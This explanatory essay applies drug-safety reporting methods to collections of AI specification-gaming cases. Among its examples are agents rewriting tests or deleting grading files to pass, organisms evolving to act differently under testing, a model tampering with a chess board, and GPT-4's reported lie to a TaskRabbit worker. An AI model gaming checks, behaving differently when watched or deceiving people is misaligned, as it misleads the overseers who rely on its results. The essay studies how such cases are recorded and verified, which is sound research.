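# Drug-safety reporting methods applied to collections of AI gaming cases

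## How drug-safety reports and AI case collections are made

Pharmacovigilance is the science of detecting, assessing and preventing the harmful effects of medicines and other medical products. Much of its data comes from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected harms from people who noticed them and chose to report them. Drug regulators have gathered these reports since the 1960s, and have had to work out what a large collection of them can and cannot show about how often a side effect happens.

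Specification gaming, or gaming for short, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective given to an AI system without achieving what its designers intended. AI researchers gather examples in case collections, which are lists or databases of individual AI failures taken from reports, and which are smaller than drug-safety databases. Drug regulators warn the public not to infer how common a side effect is from the number of reports in their databases, and most of their reasons also apply to counts of gaming cases.

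### Why side effects surface after approval

Before a medicine goes on sale, evidence about its safety in people comes from clinical trials. *Pharmacovigilance*, an explainer from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), points out that a newly licensed medicine has been given to relatively few patients, for a limited time, under conditions that may not match ordinary practice. Lakhan (2026) notes in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* that trials also have strict entry criteria, so reactions in the broader population may appear only once the drug is in wide use.

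Clinical trials can miss rare reactions. Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 10,000 and the trials enrol 3,000 people. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. Even if one case appeared, a single patient with a liver complaint would look like a coincidence. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the reaction.

### From one suspicion to a signal

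Suppose a British doctor sees a patient who developed jaundice three weeks after starting a new medicine. The doctor can report this through the Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, even if they only suspect that the medicine was the cause. The MHRA's *FOI 23/426* (2023), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, dates the scheme to 1964. At first, only health professionals could report. Patients formally joined in 2008 and are now the largest group of reporters. Reporting is voluntary for both groups, but companies have a legal duty to report.

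When the card arrives, staff check that it has the minimum details: a patient, a reporter, a suspect medicine and a reaction. They enter the rest, audit the entry and send an acknowledgement. The card doesn't have to mention the doctor's other patients who took the same medicine and were fine. Software then compares how often each drug-reaction pair appears in the database with the background frequency of other pairs, and picks out those that appear more often than expected. According to the MHRA, physicians, pharmacists and scientists then search the literature, trials, epidemiological studies and other regulators' data, and occasionally go back to the reporter with questions. A confirmed problem usually leads to a new warning, a lower dose or a narrower use, and rarely to withdrawal. Meanwhile, the report appears in a public listing about a month after receipt, according to the MHRA's *What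 is being reported*.

An American doctor would report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has long stored drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA codes each event with terms from a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, so analysts can count differently worded complaints together. In March 2026 the agency began merging FAERS and related databases into a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA said it had previously received about 6 million reports a year across seven databases.

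National reports also go to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) maintains in Sweden. VigiBase dates from 1968 and has more than 160 contributing countries, according to the database profile *VigiBase* (2026). At the end of 2025, it held 42.4 million reports and FAERS held 26.3 million (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*).

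Those totals overstate the number of separate events. Panajotovikj and Mestres looked for duplicates by matching reports on drug, reaction, age, sex, region and several other fields, allowing for one small discrepancy. Removing the duplicates left 20.3 million reports in FAERS and 39.5 million in VigiBase, with about 11.1 million appearing in both. The matching can miss duplicates, and it can also wrongly match reports about different patients with similar details. The size of FAERS before duplicates are removed is also somewhat uncertain. On 11 March 2026, the day the AEMS dashboard opened, Lakhan found 32.8 million FAERS reports on it, 6.5 million more than the end-of-2025 figure. New reports cannot explain the gap, because the dashboard showed fewer than 400,000 for 2026.

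A database's contents also depend on who reports to it. Consumers supply 53.4% of the FAERS reports that identify a reporter type, physicians 25.0% and lawyers 2.5%, excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports. In Japan's national database, physicians supply 70.5% and consumers 7.4%. The two databases would therefore look different even if the same drugs harmed the same share of patients in both countries.

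Regulators hope to find signals in these reports. UMC's *What is a signal?* describes a signal as a hypothesis that a medicine may cause an effect, usually based on more than one report, with enough evidence to justify further assessment. The legal definition in *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, which governs the monitoring of the EU's report database, also requires the suspicion to be likely enough to be worth checking. A signal may concern something new about a known side effect, such as an at-risk group or a riskier dose. It does not establish that the medicine causes the effect or how often the effect occurs.

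### What regulators rule out

The FDA warns that reports in its database can be duplicated or incomplete, that nobody has verified their contents, and that a report does not mean the drug caused the event. Before using the dashboard, visitors must click through a disclaimer that the data alone cannot be used to establish event rates, follow rates over time or compare products. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) reproduces the disclaimer. Fiscus, chief medical officer of an association of immunisation managers, expects people to make claims about rates and comparisons anyway because the data are now so easy to access.

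British and international advice is much the same. The MHRA's *FOI 24/243* (2024) says that Yellow Card data cannot show how likely a reaction is because the agency has limited information about how many people took the medicine without having one. It also warns against comparing medicines by their report counts, since reporting varies with how serious a reaction is, how easily people recognise it, how widely they use the medicine, and publicity. UMC's *VigiBase Custom Searches* tells customers to use the data to generate hypotheses, not to test them. It adds that under-reporting of the same reaction can differ between drugs, and that VigiBase reports are not a sample of patients.

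The MHRA's explanation about people who took the medicine safely accounts for only part of the difficulty. If the agency knew exactly how many people took a drug, it could compute a reporting rate (reports divided by exposure). It still could not compute the incidence (events divided by exposure), because it would not know what share of events had been reported.

Ranking products by their raw number of reports can mislead. In Lakhan's table of the most-reported products, the arthritis drug Humira is first with 662,612 reports, and aspirin has 492,061. Lakhan warns against treating these counts as measures of risk, because they depend on how often doctors prescribe a product, how long it has been on the market and reporting habits. The table also groups reports by the exact product name, so one active ingredient can appear under several entries.

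### Specification gaming and its case collections

The standard example of gaming is an AI agent playing the boat-racing computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the course as fast as possible. They also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, a common way to guide a learning system before it can complete the whole task. The agent learned to circle, hitting the same blocks again and again. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the learning algorithm worked correctly, but the objective was faulty because the extra reward had changed which behaviour scored best.

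The best-known collection of such cases is a hand-curated list. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, merged several earlier lists, including those by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, into one spreadsheet with a form for new submissions. It began with about 30 examples, and readers soon sent in some 20 more. Krakovna checked whether each one fitted the definition or was merely surprising, and estimated that the early work took around ten hours in total. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues, writing for the AI company DeepMind, counted around 60 examples. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence for AI* gives a later figure of more than 70.

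*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the spreadsheet, has columns for a title, a description, a video, the authors, the original source and whoever passed the example on, but none for the number of runs or how often the behaviour appeared. Descriptions occasionally hint at frequency. In one simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders "in rare cases" learned to take a box and run with it endlessly, but the entry gives no figure. The entries also don't use a consistent unit of counting. Karl Sims's 1994 work on evolved virtual creatures accounts for at least three entries (creatures that scored highly by clapping, falling over or twitching), while another entry rests on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back.

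None of this matters much for the list's original purpose. People shown a single loophole tend to reply that the designers should close it, and that reply is harder to defend when there are fifty. Krakovna and colleagues went a little further in 2020, when they called these behaviours common and gave the count of 60 in the same sentence. The behaviours may well have been common, but 60 examples cannot show it, because they were gathered for being striking and came from an unknown number of experiments. Publicity also added to the list. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post announcing the list, reports a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or litigation rather than by more events.

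The AI Incident Database uses news articles to document alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined it alongside a similar repository called AIAAIC, and submitted an incident to each to learn the procedure. On 5 May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Anyone may submit to either, editors review submissions before publishing them, and submitters receive nothing in return. Four named submitters supplied about half of the AI Incident Database. The articles behind the entries came mostly from American and European outlets, led by the Guardian with 143. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own incidents monitor. Agarwal and Nene say it tracks incidents in real time and does not accept public submissions.

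The inclusion criteria of these databases are poorly suited to finding gaming cases. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes has gamed its objective, but if a colleague catches the change before release, there is no harm and probably no newspaper story. Many recorded incidents also have nothing to do with gaming. Agarwal and Nene cite AIAAIC entries about a chatbot that produced fake political comments and about journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. They doubt that the journals' lapse meets the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

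Collections of user posts are the most similar to spontaneous reporting. A researcher searches a social network, as some have done with X, for posts that describe an AI system misbehaving, then sorts the results. As with a Yellow Card, the account often comes from the person who saw the event. But that person was writing for followers, who may reward a good story, and no one checked the post for the minimum details that the MHRA requires.

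### One equation for every collection

All of these collections, medical or not, obey the same accounting identity:

**expected reports = exposure × incidence × reporting fraction + false reports**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the event, such as patients treated or agent runs. Incidence is the number of events divided by exposure. The reporting fraction is the share of actual events that someone reports. False reports are entries that do not correspond to a separate real event, because the reporter was mistaken or the entry duplicates another.

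Suppose people run AI model A 10 million times, and it games its objective in 1% of runs. Model B has 1 million runs and games its objective in 5% of them. For both models, one gaming event in 10,000 leads to a report, and there are no false reports. Model A then produces 100,000 gaming events and 10 expected reports, while model B produces 50,000 events and 5 expected reports. Ranking the models by reports would make A look twice as bad, even though a run of B is five times as likely to involve gaming.

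Random variation in the counts will rarely correct this. If reports arrive independently of one another, B's count exceeds A's only about 7% of the time.

In this example, dividing reports by exposure gives the correct ratio, with one report per million runs for A and five for B. This works because the example assumes that both models have the same reporting fraction and no false reports. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold in a real collection.

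Someone who sees only A's ten reports is much worse off. Even with false reports ruled out, three unknowns remain on the right-hand side and there is one number on the left. All of these combinations fit:

| Runs | Share of runs with gaming | Reporting fraction | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
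| 100 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The gaming rates in the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and waiting for more reports would not narrow that range. If people ran A a hundred times as often, the collection would hold about 1,000 reports and random scatter would matter little, but the count would still determine only the product of the three unknowns (number of runs, incidence and reporting fraction). Learning the number of runs leaves incidence multiplied by reporting fraction, which for A is one in a million. Ten genuine reports from 10 million runs prove that gaming happened in at least one run per million, but the true rate in the example is 10,000 times that minimum.

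### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

A tablet of a given strength contains the same active ingredient this year as last, and pharmacies and health services record how many they hand out. Those records have gaps, and UMC concedes that information on a medicine's worldwide use can be limited, but the product they count stays the same. An AI model's name refers to something much less stable. Its developer may update the model without changing the name, customers attach different tools and write different instructions, and the behaviour can shift with each change. The 1% for model A is therefore an average over whatever people happened to ask of it, and it could change because the tasks changed, even if the model stayed the same.

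It is also less obvious what to count as one case with AI systems than with drugs. A patient who develops jaundice is one case. The Coast Runners agent, once trained, could circle in every race it ran, but it has only one entry in Krakovna's list. Someone could reasonably count its behavior as one event, because one training process found one loophole, or as thousands, one for each race. Companies also have no standard definition of a "run", and the developers who hold the usage logs don't have to publish them.

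Gaming is also harder to notice than a drug reaction such as jaundice, which patients can see and have every reason to report. Gaming by definition satisfies the stated objective, so the score goes up or the test passes, and the person best placed to report it may believe the system has succeeded. AI investigators do have one advantage over doctors investigating a liver injury. If someone has kept the log and the test environment, investigators can read exactly what the system did and run it again.

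## Deciding whether a reported case is genuine

Any collection of reports contains some false ones. To find them, drug-safety assessors check that a report fits the definition of the event, look for other reports of the same event, consider what else could have caused it, and grade how likely the drug is to have caused it. Someone checking a collection of AI gaming cases can follow the same steps.

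### Case definitions and duplicates

A case definition states what an event must include to count. For example, a definition of liver injury might require a blood test result above a stated level, which would exclude a patient who only felt sick. A case counts as gaming if the system satisfied the literal objective but did not achieve what the designers intended. Some entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* may not meet both conditions. In the video game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled opponents acquired overpowered weapons, apparently because a networking fault merged the statistics of different weapons. The entry doesn't name an objective that the weapons satisfied. Another entry describes an evolved circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate to function. The circuit did function, and the entry doesn't identify an intended result that it failed to achieve.

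A loose definition can also inflate a count. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. But the experimenters' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be bad ones.

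The next check is for duplicates. Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, define these as unconnected records of the same potential event. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* describes how duplicates reach the FDA. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or someone may report it both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, which then has to pass it on. The copies often differ in the details that staff would use to match them.

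Published cases are especially prone to duplication. Kiguba and colleagues report that about 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, compared with 11% of those drawn from the literature. Only about half of the reports had enough detail to check. The share can be much higher for a single drug and reaction. In FAERS, for example, 28 of 141 reports of low platelet counts after quinine were duplicates.

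Gaming stories spread in similar ways. The tweet about the robot vacuum cleaner reached Krakovna's list through a Tumblr blog. If five people post about one screenshot, a collection built from posts records one event five times. The opposite mistake is to record several events as one. Krakovna's list, for example, has a single entry for simulated hide-and-seek that covers four different exploits.

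### Grading the cause

The British doctor's patient with jaundice might have viral hepatitis or gallstones, or might be reacting to a different medicine. Assessors have to weigh these possibilities, often with incomplete records. Many use the WHO-UMC system, which UMC developed in consultation with the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. It has six categories, and all of them can be adapted to gaming:

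| Category | Suspected drug reaction | Suspected gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it faded when the drug stopped, and it is a specific, recognisable effect. Rechallenge was positive, if needed | A log shows the exploit, and closing the loophole removes the gain in score |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping | A log shows the exploit, but nobody has tested a patch |
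| Possible | The timing fits, but another disease or drug could explain the event | The score is suspicious, but a bug or an ordinary mistake could explain it |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and another cause is plausible | The log points to a fault unrelated to the objective |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are still examining it | The developer has yet to supply the logs |
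| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it | Someone remembers the case, but no record survives |

These categories apply to single reports. When several reports describe the same reaction, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* recommends the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 set of considerations for judging whether an association is causal.

The WHO-UMC categories leave a lot to judgement. The Naranjo score, which Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, introduced, replaces some of that judgement with ten questions. "Do not know" always scores zero. Suppose the jaundice cleared after the patient stopped the medicine, and tests ruled out other causes:

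| Question | Yes | No | Jaundice patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the drug restarted? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
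| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
| Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (dose not changed) |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The total is 6, which makes this case "probable". A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and zero or less "doubtful". If the doctor had not finished ruling out other causes, the score would be 4, or "possible". The total can also hide conflicting evidence. If the patient took the medicine again and stayed well, the score would fall to 5, which is still "probable".

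Naranjo and colleagues tested the score on 63 published cases, with two physicians and four pharmacists as raters. Pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of cases when they used ordinary definitions of the four categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the questionnaire. Most of the remaining disagreement was about other possible causes. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the raters were right, because there was no definitive standard to compare them with.

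The improvement also doesn't hold everywhere. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver cases in which two reviewers agreed only 45% of the time using the Naranjo score, compared with 72% using a scale designed for liver injury. A score for gaming would need its own questions too, since the Naranjo question about toxic blood levels has no obvious counterpart.

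### Stopping the drug and giving it again

Two of Naranjo's questions concern dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction fades, and rechallenge, which means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Rechallenge is usually stronger evidence, because many symptoms clear up by themselves but fewer return just when treatment restarts.

Suppose a patient develops a rash, and the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug caused it. Within two weeks of stopping the drug, 90% of the rashes it causes clear, but so do 60% of other rashes. If the rash clears, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability becomes 60%. The doctor then restarts the drug, and the rash returns within two days. If 90% of drug rashes and 5% of others return this quickly, the odds rise by a further factor of 18. They are now 27 to 1, a probability of about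 96%.

Doctors often cannot do a rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again, because it would be dangerous if the drug may have damaged the patient's liver. AI investigators usually can do the equivalent by rerunning the same model with the same prompt in the same environment. Patching the loophole is the equivalent of a dechallenge, which means stopping the drug. If a coding agent rewrote a failing test, for example, an investigator could restore the original files and run the agent again, then make the test file read-only and run it once more. If the agent passes only when it can edit the test, the loophole explains the pass. In an isolated environment, the investigator can repeat this hundreds of times without harming anyone.

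A failed rerun is weak evidence against a case because language models usually vary from run to run. If a model games a particular task in 1% of runs, 100 reruns will miss the behaviour about 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If a complete log shows the original exploit, failure to reproduce it is not a reason to reject the case.

Small differences in the environment can also matter. In one of the list's entries, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator instead produced a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. The same circuit might well fail in an empty room, even though the original event was real.

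A patch can give misleading results if the system keeps learning. In another entry, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted those that outpaced their parents. The organisms evolved to behave differently in the test environment. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some still passed. Someone who looked only at replication rates might conclude that the patch had done nothing. A cleaner dechallenge would patch the loophole while holding the system fixed.

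None of this is possible if the system no longer exists. A company may withdraw a hosted model, or update it under the same name, so that a rerun tests a different model. Simulators and data files also get lost. The list's entry on an image classifier that inferred labels from where files were stored on a hard drive is based on a comment in an online forum. If the commenter kept no logs and no copy of the drive, the case is unassessable, even if it sounds plausible.

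### What happened to published anecdotes

Medical journals have long printed reports of suspected drug reactions in one or a few patients, and two studies checked years later whether such reports had proved correct. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took 52 first reports from four leading journals in 1963, the year before the Yellow Card scheme began. Five were deliberate studies and 47 were anecdotes.

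Venning judged 28 of the 47 reports convincing on the evidence they contained. In 14 of these, the cause was obvious because, for example, the patient collapsed immediately or the damage was where the drug went in. The other 14 had good supporting evidence, such as a positive rechallenge or a known pharmacological mechanism. The remaining 19 reports needed verification. Over the next 18 years, further evidence confirmed seven of them, and 12 remained unconfirmed.

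Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 (74%) can therefore be counted as correct, but only seven of the 19 uncertain ones (37%) were ever confirmed. Venning considered the second figure more useful to regulators, because the uncertain reports are the ones they need help with. The first figure is also less secure, because Venning accepted most of the 35 correct reports on their own evidence. Some of the unconfirmed reactions may still be real, since confirmation can be slow. The link between oral contraceptives and heart attacks took seven years to verify and 13 to gain general acceptance.

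Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, asked how often anyone follows up such reports. They collected case reports of new suspected reactions published in five medical journals in 1997, then searched in 2003 for later research. Of 63 suspected reactions, 52 (83%) had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. One standard British reference book added warnings for 15 of the suspected reactions and another for seven, but only one of the reactions added to each book had been confirmed.

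More data has not solved the problem. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) examined 56 new signals that researchers had detected by statistical analysis of report databases, and found no later study confirming any of them.

The low confirmation rates mean that a case can circulate for years without becoming any better established. For example, a gaming story that a hundred papers cite may still rest on one post that nobody has checked. The rates don't mean that most of the suspicions were false, because hardly anyone tested them.

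### When one report is enough

Sometimes a single report leaves nothing to confirm. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds of drug reaction for which this is true:

- The drug or a product of its breakdown is physically present in the damage, as when a kidney stone consists of the drug.
- The location or pattern of the injury is specific to the drug, as when a chemotherapy drug leaks from a vein and damages the tissue around it.
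- A physical test reproduces the effect, as when a patch of skin reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light but not to suitable controls.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches the one in the product, such as the live virus in a mumps vaccine.

They compare the first kind to catching a culprit at the scene of the crime, but warn that the suspect is sometimes a bystander. For example, a kidney stone that contains only a little of the drug may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later.

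Gaming can leave equally direct evidence. The list includes a program-repair algorithm whose score depended on matching a file of correct outputs. The algorithm deleted the file and made the program output nothing. A saved copy of the code containing the deletion command would be the same kind of evidence as the kidney stone. An investigator would still need to show that the deletion produced the score, since the command could be present without having affected it.

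### A disputed key in Montezuma's Revenge

One entry in the list describes an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. According to the entry, the agent learned to make a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the original game console. The entry includes a caveat that the key's reappearance may be an intended feature of the game.

That note affects the case definition. If the designers wanted the agent to play the game well, and the reappearing key is part of the game, the agent did what they wanted. If the key reappears because of a flaw, the agent earned its points in a way the designers presumably did not intend.

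A duplicate check that matched entries on game, object and year would wrongly merge this case with another that also involves Montezuma's Revenge and a key. The other entry describes a different exploit, in which a learned reward model gave the agent credit for appearing to grab the key when it had not.

The entry links to a video, so there is little doubt that the key reappeared, but the cause is unclear. An investigator with the agent's recorded inputs could replay them in the same emulator as a rechallenge, and then in one without the suspected flaw as a dechallenge. If the key came back in both, the flaw would not be the explanation. The investigator would still need to find out whether the game's programmers intended this, perhaps from the manual or the original code. Until someone does this, "possible" is the WHO-UMC category that fits best.

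### Anecdotes as proof of possibility

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to how researchers use anecdotes in studies of scheming, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were impressed by moments such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

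The main AI example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. In WHO-UMC terms, another cause is plausible and the information that would rule it out is missing.

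One reply is that an anecdote only has to show that something can happen. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported that a simulated trading agent hid its use of an insider tip. They called this result an "existence proof" and declined to infer how likely the behaviour was in practice. If an engineer says that no agent would delete the file used to grade it, one verified case proves the engineer wrong.

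Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single event may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out might be cheating or might have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern would show which. This is a strong objection to claims about scheming, which depend on intent, but a weaker one to claims about gaming, whose definition doesn't require it. The deleted file shows that the scoring method had a loophole and that the algorithm reached it, whether or not it would do so again. The objection is strong again when someone goes from claiming that this can happen to claiming that these systems tend to do it.

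### Why verified cases do not give a frequency

Checking cases removes only the false reports from the reports equation. Even if every remaining case is genuine and the number of runs is known, the gaming rate can't be calculated because the reporting fraction is unknown. Aronson and Hauben similarly concede that measuring the risk of their definitive reactions still requires separate studies.

Verification can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two models each have 100 genuine reports. Users of the first can export full logs, so investigators confirm 80 cases. The developer of the second has withdrawn it, so investigators confirm only 20. The first model appears to have four times as many cases only because its cases are easier to verify.

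Rerunning a verified case gives an estimate of how often the model games on that prompt in that environment. If the model games in 30 of 100 reruns, the estimate is 30%. The investigator chose that setup because gaming had already happened there, so the 30% is not an estimate of the rate across the tasks people ordinarily give the model.

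## Estimating how many cases go unreported

An analyst estimates the number of events by dividing the number of verified reports by the reporting fraction, which is the share of events that get reported. If 100 verified reports represent 5% of the events, there were 2,000 events. Drug-safety researchers have measured this fraction many times, usually by searching intensively for side effects in a group of patients and then checking how many had reached a reporting system.

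*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries, using any method and in any setting. The studies yielded 43 estimates. In the median estimate, 94% of the reactions that researchers had found by intensive searching were missing from the local, regional or national reporting system. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

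The number of events per report varies widely within that range. If 82% of events go unreported, each report represents between five and six events. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50. Someone with 100 reports could therefore defend any total from about 560 to 5,000 events using only rates from the middle half of the published estimates.

### Comparing reports with a fuller count

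The most direct way to estimate a reporting fraction is to find a source that records nearly every case and compare the reports with it. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) did this for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. The researchers contacted 22 burn centres, and 14 of them gave a total of 250 cases, which puts the reporting fraction at 10%.

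Hospital discharge records gave a lower reporting fraction, about 4%. They showed 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other skin conditions, and the researchers estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis. Both denominators are uncertain. The first omits eight burn centres, and the second depends heavily on the 15.5% estimate. If the true share were 10%, there would have been about 435 cases and the fraction would be nearly 6%.

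Researchers can also compare rates, without matching individual patients. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, divided the number of reports by the number of vaccine doses, then divided this reporting rate by the event's rate in controlled studies. McAdams and colleagues (2008) estimated how fully cases of rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, were reported among people taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

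Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, applied the rate method to the system that collects reports about vaccines in the United States. For the true rates they used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a group of healthcare organisations whose electronic records link vaccinations to later diagnoses. One of the events was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. After the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, the calculation went as follows:

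- The Datalink had 9 cases in 1,480,135 doses, or 6.08 per million.
- VAERS had 86 reports for an estimated 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million.
- The reporting fraction was 1.33 / 6.08, or about 22%.

With only nine cases, the fraction could be anywhere from about 12% to 48% from chance variation alone. The 64% figure for the same syndrome after human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination is even less certain, because the Datalink had only one case in 2.8 million doses. A second case would have halved the estimate.

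The result also depends on how strictly researchers check the reports. Miller and colleagues give two figures for the fraction of anaphylaxis cases (severe allergic reactions) after one pneumococcal vaccine that were reported. The fraction was 13% when reviewers required each report to meet a case definition or include a physician's diagnosis, and 27% in a review of a slightly different period that accepted every report with a matching code.

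A company could use its logs to estimate how many cases of gaming go unreported. Suppose it checks the logs of every run of a coding agent for a week and finds 400 cases of gaming. If users had reported eight of them, the reporting fraction is 2%. If users then send in 30 reports the following month, the company can estimate that there were 1,500 cases that month. This works only if the users, their tasks and the way they report stay much the same. The count of 400 may also need correcting for mistakes by the people or software that checked the runs.

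### Why one multiplier does not fit all events

Measured reporting fractions differ too much for one typical value to apply everywhere. Miller and colleagues cite Rosenthal and Chen's estimates that VAERS received reports of 68% of the polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of the rashes that followed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, found a far smaller fraction for glaucoma eye drops made by their employer. Staff telephoned 246 patients in Peru and recorded about 64 reactions per 10,000 daily doses. The company's spontaneous reports from 13 other countries came to 0.0038 per 10,000 daily doses sold, or about 0.006% of the rate in the calls. Some patients may not have used all the drops they bought, and asking about symptoms brings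 up very mild ones. Both could make the fraction too low, but even if it were 100 times higher, it would still be under 1%.

| Event | Share reported | Events per report |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine | 76% | 1.3 |
| Polio caused by the oral vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the pandemic flu vaccine, US servicemen aged 17 to 44 | 55% | 1.8 |
| The same syndrome and vaccine, US civilian men aged 17 to 44 | 15% | 7 |
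| Anaphylaxis after seasonal flu vaccines | 13% | 8 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis in Canada, using discharge records | 4% | 27 |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | under 1% | more than 100 |
| Any reaction to the glaucoma drops | 0.006% | 16,600 |

Severity explains only some of the variation. One of the table's two figures for anaphylaxis after flu vaccines is almost six times the other. Miller and colleagues suggest that the higher one may reflect efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic. They also suggest that military reporting policy may explain the difference between servicemen and civilians, although those two figures rest on only five and eight reports. Hazell and Shakir found that even serious reactions had a median under-reporting rate of 95% in five hospital studies.

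Reporting rates also vary by place. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, contrast the Canadian result with a study at a single Australian centre, where staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

The fraction of cases reported can also change over time. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided each year's reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. Between 2017 and 2020, reports of non-serious reactions rose from 0.9 to 9.5 per 10,000 patients, while the rate for serious reactions stayed roughly level. The most likely cause was an EU rule that made companies forward non-serious reports to the European database. If the reactions did not become more common, a multiplier correct for non-serious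 reactions in 2017 would have been about ten times too large by 2020. Dubrall and colleagues conclude that most older studies of under-reporting are probably out of date.

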